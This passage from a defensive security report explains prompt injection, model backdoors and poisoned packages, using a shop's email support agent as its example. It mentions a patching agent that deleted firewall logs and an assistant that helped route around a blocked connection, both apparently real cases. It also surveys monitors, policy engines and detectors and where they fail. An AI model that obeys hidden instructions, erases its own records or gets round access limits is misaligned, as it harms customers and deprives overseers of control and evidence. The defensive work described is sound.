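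Training can also make an agent resist attacks by making it less useful, for example if it learns to abandon its task whenever a document looks suspicious. Supervised fine-tuning gave the lower hijacking rates in the table, but cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40% to about 16%. Qwen3-4B's share fell from 62% to 49% or 54%, depending on the collection. PIPETTE trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and gives feedback on parts of its output as well as the final result. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. Attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times still hijacked up to four of the 40 tasks.

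The four models in the study had at most 27 billion parameters, and the adaptive attacks came from a model with only 4 billion. The results may not carry over to the largest models, or to attackers who use stronger ones. They still suggest that when a supplier boasts of training on thousands of attacks, the shop should ask how many different techniques those attacks used, how well the agent resisted an attacker with hundreds of tries, and how much ordinary work it still completed.

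### How often attacks succeed now

The success rate of attacks on a current model can be close to zero or well above half, depending on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports five results for that model, shown below with and without Anthropic's extra safeguards. The safeguards include "probes" that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and, in the browser test, a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls.

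| Setting | Source of the attacks | Successful attempts without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 37 scenarios | Public hacking contests | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker optimised on these scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.6% | 0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker trained on these scenarios | 9.3% | 2.1% |
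| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | A stronger version of that attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% |

In the last two rows, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios. With the safeguards on, the stronger version still got through at least once in 36 of them.

Those two rows show that a low attack success rate is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, let through 2.7% of the older attacker's attempts and 91% of the newer one's in the same scenarios. Gray Swan, the security firm that built both attackers, had trained the newer one for longer and on a more varied set of attacks.

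*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, published by The Decoder, describes a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on, compared with 3.7% without them. That is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, a true success rate of about 2.3% would still produce no successes one time in 20. The scenarios aren't a random sample, because attackers look for whatever works. Attackers who adapt to a defence have repeatedly defeated published defences.

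Anthropic argues that its coding tests are harsher than real life, since a real attacker can't usually practise on the target's exact set-up and risks detection with each attempt. This is fair, but it only partly applies to the shop. Strangers can't see the support agent's traces, but they can send it as many emails as they like and read the replies.

Anthropic has a separate filter that passes requests that look like hacking from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was against the older model, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The hacking filter had therefore weakened the protection against hijacking, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. These results don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter had removed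 the requests that looked most like attacks. The shop has less reason to worry, since in the contest-based test fewer than 10% of tool-use runs went to the older model and no tool-use attack succeeded within 15 attempts.

Resistance to attack varies widely between companies' models. On the same contest-based test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Against most of the other models, they succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, ranks Google's models first. It hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and bases them on attacks that PromptArmor has found in real products.

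| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded (PromptArmor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% |

The margins of error are between two and five points, so the order of neighbouring models means little. PromptArmor also has an interest in showing that attacks work. Still, the gap between the top and bottom of its table is far too large to be chance. Choosing a resistant model may be the biggest reduction in risk the shop can get without writing code.

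Attack success rates have probably fallen over the past year, but the tests have changed too much to say by how much. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave success rates for strong attacks on that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and 57.1% with them. The same model's score can also change when the test changes. Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's contest attacks was 2.0% when the model came out, and 4.8% in Fable 5.1's system card, which used a later version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

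In the figures for Opus 4.5, an attacker's chance of success also grows with retries. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 4.7% per attempt, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, especially after 100. This suggests that some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail within a few attempts, so retries help an attacker mainly by finding the weak scenarios.

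If 0.1% of the shop's 3,650 hostile emails a year succeeded, its agent would be hijacked about four times a year. At 12.8%, it would be hijacked about 467 times. The shop's actual rate could be different, because nobody ran these tests on its agent.

### Flaws in what others supply

A backdoor is built into the model itself, unlike prompt injection, which arrives in something the agent reads. An attacker trains the model to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase, and then to do something harmful. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model will probably pass them. A code analyser can't find the backdoor either, because the model's weights are billions of numbers, with no line of code that contains the harmful rule.

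Chu describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that covers eight ways of planting backdoors, and NeuroStrike, a study of attacks on a model's individual neurons. Those attacks survived the training from human feedback that developers use to make models safer, so later training of this kind does not guarantee that a model is clean. Research on the subject is still thin, with only six of the survey's 116 papers placed in the category for such threats in the model itself.

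Most precautions the shop can take concern the supplier. If it runs an open model, it can check that its copy matches the one the developer published. This would expose tampering after publication, but not a backdoor that was there from the start. If it rents a model over the internet, it can't inspect the weights. It can choose a developer with a reputation to lose and limit the agent's access so that a triggered backdoor could do little harm.

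Tools that run on somebody else's machines raise a similar problem, and judging by Ox Security's figures, most MCP servers work this way. The shop may test such a tool thoroughly and approve it, but the publisher can change the code the next day without changing anything on the shop's side. The harness could keep a copy of the approved tool description and stop if the description changes. That would catch new instructions aimed at the model, but not a server that had started to keep the customer data it receives. To prevent that, the shop has to run the tool itself, send it less data or do without it.

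Installing updates immediately, which is usually good security advice, can expose an organisation to malicious packages. In March 2026, attackers published a poisoned release of LiteLLM, an open-source package that gives programs a single way to call language models from many companies. Such a package handles the keys to the model services that an agent uses, and it runs with the harness's privileges. An organisation that installs every update immediately is among the first to receive a release like this, before there is a patch or public warning. A scanner that looks for known flaws therefore has nothing to match it against.

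The shop can protect itself by fixing the exact version of each package it uses and waiting a few days before accepting a new version, so that others have time to notice problems. If it has already run a poisoned version, it has to go back to the old one and also replace every key the package could reach, because the attacker may have copied them.

Waiting to install new versions also delays repairs to flaws that attackers already know about. A sensible compromise is to install urgent security fixes quickly, after someone has reviewed the changes, and to delay everything else. The review is necessary because attackers can label a poisoned release as an urgent fix.

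## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even with patched code, a resistant model and careful suppliers, the shop should expect an email to hijack its agent eventually. What the attacker gains then depends on what the harness lets the agent do. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. Microsoft has a similar rule of thumb, that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything it can do for its user, and that the model can do any of those things by mistake.

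### Giving the agent less access

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The shop's agent has a database credential that covers every customer, but it needs only one customer's records to answer an email. The harness could work out whose account the email concerns before the model runs, and supply a credential that opens only that account and expires when the run ends. If hidden text then causes the model to request another customer's records, the database rejects the request.

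This works only if the shop knows who wrote the email, and attackers can easily forge a sender's address. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a furniture retailer with a similar chatbot ask customers to log in when the chatbot tries to act on an order, or lock each session to one customer's data. The shop could likewise send customers a login link before its agent opens their records.

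The shop can also narrow its tools. The refund tool could pay only the card used for the order. The reply tool could have no recipient field and always send to the address on the account. The ten hostile emails would then fail even if the model obeyed them, because the model could not read another customer's record or write to an outside address.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools for its current task, and building sensitive tools whose actions people can preview and reverse. AWS's *Agentic security* adds that each agent should have its own identity and temporary credentials. Some research systems go further and grant permission for one action at a time. *AgentCap* (2026) issues a signed, short-lived permission for a particular action on a particular resource, and a gateway checks it before the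 tool runs. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) has a language model draft such permissions for each task, and ordinary code validates them before any action takes effect.

Least privilege makes an agent somewhat less useful, because the agent will fail at unusual but honest requests. If a customer asks about a present that her sister ordered for her, an agent limited to the customer's own account can't help. Somebody also has to work out what access each job needs.

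### Letting privileges follow the text

An agent reads text from people with different rights, so any fixed set of permissions will be too broad for some of it. A stricter rule reduces the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While a shop's support agent reads a customer's email, it can do only what that customer could do on the shop's website. An attacker who hijacks the agent gains no extra power, and so has no reason to exploit it as a confused deputy.

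*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects current defences to a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. In Biba's model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust, and a program can't change anything at a higher level than its own. The shop needs a finer-grained version, because its customers are all equally untrusted but have rights to different orders.

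The rule is hard to apply when an email contains several people's words. Suppose a customer forwards a courier's message saying the parcel is lost. The courier has no right to order a refund, so a strict harness would refuse a genuine claim. The shop could treat the forwarded words as the customer's own, but then it could no longer count them as evidence from the courier.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

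*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a quick test for whether an attacker can use an agent to steal data. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent can leak data by requesting a web address that contains it, loading an image, or showing the user a link to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the agent's way of sending data out, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers.

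Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the test into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's test because it also covers changes the agent can make. An agent that could issue refunds but not send messages would pass Willison's test but break the Rule of Two.

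The support agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' emails, opens customer records and sends refunds and replies. The shop could remove any one of them, but each removal would have a drawback.

| What the shop removes | How | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent reads mail only from staff and known suppliers | Customers get no help from it |
| Private data | The agent loses the look-up tool | It can answer only general questions, such as how long delivery takes |
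| Unsupervised actions | Staff approve every refund and reply | At 30 seconds per email, about 104 people working eight-hour days |

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This doesn't suit the shop, because its agent has to write to the customer after looking up the order.

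Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, including false statements in an agent's answers. Even without the look-up tool, a hijacked support agent could make absurd promises in the shop's name.

AWS recommends designs in which no single component has all three parts of the trifecta. In the shop, one model could read the email and another could act on the records. But if the first model passes on a summary in its own words, the summary can include instructions hidden in the email. The shop therefore has to control what passes between the two models.

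### How CaMeL works

In 2023, Willison proposed a "dual LLM" design. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, extends this design by recording where each piece of data came from.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates CaMeL with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. With details from Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, the process is as follows:

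1. The privileged model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with lines that fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and asks for an address. This model can return a value but can't call a tool or change the program.
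4. The interpreter tags the value with its sources and with a list of who may read it. The address came from an untrusted email, so it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. In this example, the policy always allows fetching an email but allows sending one only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user.

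Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to send the company's accounts to an attacker. The program has no line that does this, and the email can't add one. The hidden text might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to that address, but CaMeL's policy detects that it came from an untrusted source.

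*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves mathematically that if a system labels some data as untrusted, changes to that data can't affect any value the system treats as trusted. The proof doesn't help if the label is wrong. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these systems usually trust whatever the user types, although someone can trick a user into pasting hostile text.

CaMeL fits the shop poorly because it is designed for a trusted user whose request goes to the privileged model, whereas the support agent's requests come from strangers. The privileged model could receive only the shop's standing instructions, so it would have to write its program without any customer's request. The program would sort each email into a category, extract the order number, look up the order, and issue a refund or reply. It would be much the same for every email, and the shop's engineers could write it themselves.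 CaMeL's list of permitted readers would still be useful, since a policy could block the agent from sending a record to anyone except its owner.

### CaMeL's results and what came after

CaMeL's best-known results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. Narisetty and colleagues report that, under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's model o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL was meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output.

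Those tasks suited CaMeL because only six of the 97 required an agent to change its plan after reading something (Li, Wen and colleagues, *AgentDyn*, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks, all of which require this and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the shopper to log in. CaMeL completed none of them, with or without an attack, according to *AgentDyn* figures cited in *AutoDojo* (2026). No attack succeeded either, but only because the agent did no work. *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each new set of tools, so missing policies may explain part of the failure.

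CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect ways to leak data from it, one of which relies on triggering an error. CaMeL also isn't designed to stop attacks that only produce misleading text, such as a false summary.

Later systems try to recover some of the lost usefulness. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental release of FIDES, which lets the model choose each action as it goes. FIDES labels data by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is, and the whole run takes on the strictest labels of anything the agent has read. In Microsoft's example, a public bug report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. If the agent reads the file, the run counts as private, and FIDES blocks the comment because the comment tool accepts only public data. But if a programmer forgets to label a source, FIDES treats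 it as trusted and public.

Labels that can only get stricter cause "label creep", in which the agent can do less and less as it reads more. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in systems of different sizes and layouts. A better layout reduced it but couldn't fully prevent it, so they argue for ways to relax labels safely. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how policies affect task completion on AgentDojo without attacks. An agent with only a built-in defence completed 83.7% of tasks, compared with 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from and 33.2% under FIDES's policy.

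*APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue after it blocks an action. It also describes Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that shows the agent the policies so that it can plan around them or ask a person. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it runs and has the privileged model repair it if it breaks a rule. This can enforce the order of steps, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer. *SPA* (2026) discusses planners that don't see the descriptions of installed tools, which would keep out instructions hidden there, but a plan made this way fails if no installed tool matches what it needs.

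*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so its plans must cover whatever might appear. They had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and steer the agent down a branch that the plan already contained.

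### Simpler designs for a single job

An agent with one narrow job may not need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for specific applications. They describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

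| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list | Requests that nobody foresaw fail |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what a planned email contains | The agent can't adapt its plan |
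| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something narrow, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged | The task has to split into pieces |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans while a quarantined one reads | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns | Planning without seeing the data is harder |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt data that the program uses | As for dual LLM, and CaMeL also needs policies |
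| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's words after turning them into a query | Influence the query | The answer can't reflect details in the deleted text |

The suggested defences for the furniture retailer's chatbot are the action selector and context minimisation. The shop could combine these with a quarantined reader, which would turn each email into a short form with an order number and a reason chosen from a list. Ordinary code would check the form and act on it, and the reply would come from a template. The form can't carry hidden instructions because it has no space for free text.

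The shop would lose much of the benefit of using a language model. A template isn't enough for a customer who writes that the parcel came but the present inside is for a funeral on Friday. If 15% of emails didn't fit the form, staff would have to answer 15,000 a day.

### Refusing what no rule allows

Whichever design the shop chooses, it can put a policy engine between the model and the tools. This is ordinary software that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. Under "default-deny", it refuses every call that no rule permits, so a forgotten rule blocks a legitimate call instead of creating a security hole.

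Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute say the most critical design pattern for securing agents is to deny tool calls by default, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They also recommend filtering records by the user's permissions before passing them to the model.

The guidance names two tools for running such rules at scale, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. AWS has sold a policy engine based on Cedar since March 2026. As its partner Netskope's *Governing Agentic AI at the Decision Point* explains, each rule names who is asking, the action and the resource, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. The shop might permit only these calls:

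- look up an order that belongs to the verified sender
- refund up to £40 to the original card, once per order, unless the courier has recorded a delivery
- send a reply to the address on the account

Similar rules limit misuse by staff. For example, the engine could show an employee a customer's address only if that customer has an open complaint, which would stop most attempts to look up a former partner's address.

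Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, an open-source engine of this type, with a small open model on part of AgentDojo. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then tried to get Progent to loosen its rules with an attack that presented the harmful action as already authorised, which succeeded 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that this low rate may partly reflect a weak attack. Nobody has yet tested these engines as thoroughly as the filters that adaptive attackers have broken.

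Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The agent completed as many banking tasks as before but fewer than half as many tasks on the messaging service Slack. Each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model, because Progent uses one to write and update its rules during a run. The shop's engineers can avoid the extra calls by writing their few rules in advance, but they will have to revise the rules whenever the agent's job changes.

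### Network allowlists and sandboxes

A policy engine checks only the calls that pass through it, so a malicious package running inside the harness can bypass it by opening its own connection to the internet. A network allowlist reduces the ways to send stolen data out by limiting the harness to addresses the shop has approved, such as its database, mail server and model supplier.

Stolen data can still leave through an approved address if outsiders can read what arrives there. The shop's allowlist has to include its mail server, so it can't stop a leak by email. Meta suggests that agents that browse open only addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones they composed themselves, because an agent can write private data into an address. Allowlists can also block legitimate work. If a courier moves its tracking page, the agent can't check deliveries until somebody updates the list.

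A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and connections a process can reach. It matters most for agents that run code. The security company Sophos notes that OpenClaw can run tool calls in a separate container for each session, but that users have to switch this on. OpenClaw's documentation warns that this isolation isn't perfect. The tool nono has the operating system block access to sensitive files and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory.

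Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The support agent runs no code, so the shop would gain more by sandboxing the accounts department's coding agent. But even a sandbox can't protect data that the agent is allowed to read and send.

### Asking a person to confirm

A person can judge cases that no rule anticipates, but people who approve many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

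Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. Even so, the shop shouldn't expect an employee to catch one hostile reply among hundreds.

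Asking for approval less often may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. Under the SANS and AWS guidance, a person reviews high-impact actions however confident the system is, and low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. If the shop required staff approval only for refunds above £40, reviewing 300 a day at two minutes each would take ten hours.

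Reviewers also need context, because the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. A request to approve a £60 refund looks the same whether it is the customer's first claim or the fifth this month. The reviewer should see the email, the courier's record and the customer's earlier claims beside the approve button.

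### Harm that the job still permits

The shop's agent must be able to issue refunds, so a hijacked agent can issue them too. *AgentCap* notes that narrow permissions aren't enough when an attacker changes the details of an otherwise legitimate call. An injection might change the refund's order number or amount, and the engine will allow the call if the new values satisfy the rules.

An attacker can sometimes misuse an agent without an injection. Suppose a shop lets its agent pay refunds to a new bank account when a customer's card has expired. An attacker who has taken over the customer's mailbox can reset the shop password, log in and request a refund to their own bank account. The request passes every check because the order exists, belongs to the logged-in customer, hasn't been refunded before and is under the limit, so the agent pays the attacker. The shop could forbid refunds to new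 bank accounts, but honest customers with expired cards would then have to wait for staff. Even with that rule, a customer could falsely claim that an unrecorded delivery never arrived.

Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem for these defences is tasks in which untrusted text has to drive a consequential action. Nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks defenders can secure. The usual answer is to ask a person, but the attacker can deceive that person too.

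The shop can at least limit the total loss. If it allows 1,000 automatic refunds a day of at most £40 each, fraud through the agent can't cost more than £40,000 a day. A much lower cap would delay honest refunds, and an attacker could use up the allowance on purpose. Below the cap, a fraudulent refund can be the same tool call as an honest one, so the shop has to use context to tell them apart, such as the wording of the email, the account's earlier claims and similar requests from other customers that day.

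## Recording an agent's actions and recognising misuse

The shop can judge a refund in context only if it has recorded what its agent read, requested and did. Detectors search those records for signs of misuse, some while the agent is working and others after it has finished. To keep the examples simple, suppose the shop hasn't yet restricted its agent's access, so the agent can open any customer's record and write to any address.

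### What to record

Evidence of misuse can turn up at five layers of the system.

| Layer | What to record | What it might show in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Each prompt and response, any visible reasoning, and the model's version | An email with hidden text, followed by a request for a second customer's record |
| Harness | Each tool call with its inputs, result and time, and whether a rule allowed it | A reply that contains the second customer's address |
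| Host | Programs that start and files they open on the machine that runs the harness | A newly updated package reading the file of credentials |
| Network | The destination, time and size of each connection | A connection to a server the shop has never used |
| Identity | The creation and use of each credential, and each change of permissions | The agent's database credential in use on an unknown machine |

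Hijacking an agent through email leaves almost nothing unusual at the host or network layer, because the harness runs the same programs and contacts the same servers as usual. A malicious package can instead open its own connection without making a tool call, so the activity appears in network records but not in the agent's tool-call log. Google covers the two cases with separate services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. One service looks for suspicious patterns in an agent's reasoning, while the other looks for connections to known malicious addresses and for reverse shells, in which a compromised machine contacts an attacker and accepts commands.

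It is easy to forget to log the identity layer, where access tokens are created. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an employee whose AI assistant couldn't open the company's internal documentation through its official connection. The employee asked whether a new access token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. Records of the official connection would show only the refusal, but a record of newly created tokens would reveal the workaround.

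If the average trace takes up 50 kilobytes, the shop's 100,000 runs a day add about five gigabytes, which is affordable to store. The contents are a bigger worry, because full traces hold a second copy of customers' addresses and complaints, along with any password a tool returns. The shop could keep the full text for a few weeks, and only account numbers, tool names and times for longer. This would make slow attacks harder to detect, because several kinds of detector need the text.

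### Tying an action to an agent and its assignment

Suppose a customer complains that a stranger has her home address. The shop searches the database log and finds six look-ups of her record that week, all under one login that the support agent shares with the website and a reporting program. Nothing connects any of the look-ups to an email.

The shop can avoid this by giving the agent its own identity, as Google now does for agents on its Gemini Enterprise platform, and by numbering each run. The harness attaches the run's number to every tool call, and the database and mail server store it in their logs. The first entry for each run records which email the agent is answering, who sent it, whether the sender has logged in, and which versions of the model, instructions and tools are in use. The shop can then work back from the customer's record to the look-up, the run and the hostile email.

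The harness has to supply each run's number, since a hijacked model could supply a false one. If one agent hands work to another, the second agent's run needs its own number and the number of the run that started it. When an employee starts a run, the assignment should also include their name, or the shop won't be able to tell an employee's misuse from a hijacking.

### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

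An agent that can edit its own records can destroy the evidence of its misuse, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of the patching agent that deleted firewall logs. The shop should therefore send each record straight to a separate store that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent or harness change old ones. The harness should write the entry for a tool call before running it, so that the call is recorded even if it crashes halfway through.

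Each entry can also include a cryptographic hash of the one before it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. If someone alters or removes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. The shop needs to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, because an intruder who controlled the whole log could otherwise recompute them all.

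These measures protect only entries that have already reached the store. A malicious package inside the harness can stop it from sending entries or make it send false ones, so the shop should compare records from independent systems. If the harness recorded 100,000 replies yesterday and the mail server sent 100,007, the shop has to find out where the other seven came from. An alarm should also go off if the harness suddenly stops sending entries.

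### Fixed rules and canary records

The simplest detector is a fixed rule applied to each tool call. For example, the shop's harness could search every outgoing reply for postal addresses and raise an alarm if one belongs to someone other than the recipient. This would catch most of the ten hostile emails if the hijacked agent copied the stolen record into its reply.

Whether a check can prevent harm depends on when it runs. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) describes a program from the security company GitGuardian that scans coding agents' work for passwords and access keys. It checks the user's prompt before the model receives it, each tool call before it runs, and the tool's output afterwards. The first two checks can block the agent, but the third can only notify the user because the tool has already run.

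Fixed rules add little delay. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source defences for agents, which include CodeShield, a rule-based scanner for insecure code. CodeShield's first pass takes about 60 milliseconds and settles about 90% of cases. The rest go to a closer analysis that takes about 300 milliseconds. On a hand-labelled sample of code written by language models, CodeShield found 79% of the insecure code, and 96% of its alarms were correct. A shop's agent would need different rules, but they should run about as fast.

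Rules detect only the kinds of misuse that someone thought to describe. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 passwords, keys and other secrets in settings files that users of Anthropic's coding agent had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that two popular secret scanners miss most passwords inside saved commands, because they look for the standard formats of access keys and a password can look like any other word. Similarly, a rule about addresses would not help the shop detect a false claim about a lost parcel.

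Canary records can detect misuse without a description of the attack. A canary is a false record that no legitimate task requires, such as an invented customer with no orders. The shop adds some to its database and sets an alarm for whenever one is read. An alarm is strong evidence that something is wrong, once the shop has excluded backups and other programs that read every record. The check doesn't slow the agent and requires only the database's log.

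Canaries are more likely to catch a thief who takes more records. If a share *c* of the records are canaries and an attacker reads *k* records at random, the chance of touching at least one canary is 1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 1,000 canaries among a million records, an attacker who copies 3,000 records has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. An attacker who gets 36 records in a year, one from each successful email, has about a 3.5% chance. Someone looking for a particular person's address will never touch a canary. Canaries are therefore an easy way to detect bulk theft, but they are unlikely to detect an attack like the shop's ten emails.

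### Baselines of normal behaviour

Another approach is to learn what the agent normally does and flag departures from it. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) describes the classic version, a system that keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour. It compares every new entry in the computer's records with the matching profile, updates the profile and reports anything abnormal. One of its tests flags a count that lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the average.

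Suppose the support agent opens 1.1 customer records per email on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A limit set four standard deviations above the average is 2.7 records. A run that opens 40 records would raise an alarm, but a hijacked run that steals one record after opening the sender's wouldn't, because two records is a normal count. Denning also proposed measuring how likely one type of event is to follow another, which is closer to how current detectors for agents work.

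Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, apply the idea to sequences of tool calls. In the shop, their system would work like this:

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools records each call's name, inputs, output and place in the order. The detector doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.
2. A program sorts the tools into levels, according to the order in which normal runs use them. Tools that normal runs use in either order share a level.
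3. The program cuts the runs into short units, such as "look up the order, check with the courier, issue the refund".
4. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. A refund, for instance, might always follow a courier's report of a loss.
5. When a new run arrives, the detector checks whether its units have occurred before. If they have, it checks whether the conditions hold.

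A hijacked run that looks up another customer before replying fails the first check if no normal run has done the same. A run that refunds a delivered parcel fails the second check, even though its sequence of actions is familiar.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one that sends patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of abnormal hospital runs and 93% of abnormal purchasing runs. The same model caught 78% and 76% when it judged the runs without a baseline. Judging from the reported figures, TraceAegis also flagged about 3% of normal hospital runs and 7% of normal purchasing runs. In a test with a different language model, removing the step that cuts runs into units lowered the share of abnormal hospital runs caught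 from 97% to 58%.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in software. The company's testers planted hostile instructions, some of which made the agent write its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs with an altered sequence of actions. This is encouraging because the agent was in real use, but they don't give a false-positive rate (the share of harmless runs flagged) for that test.

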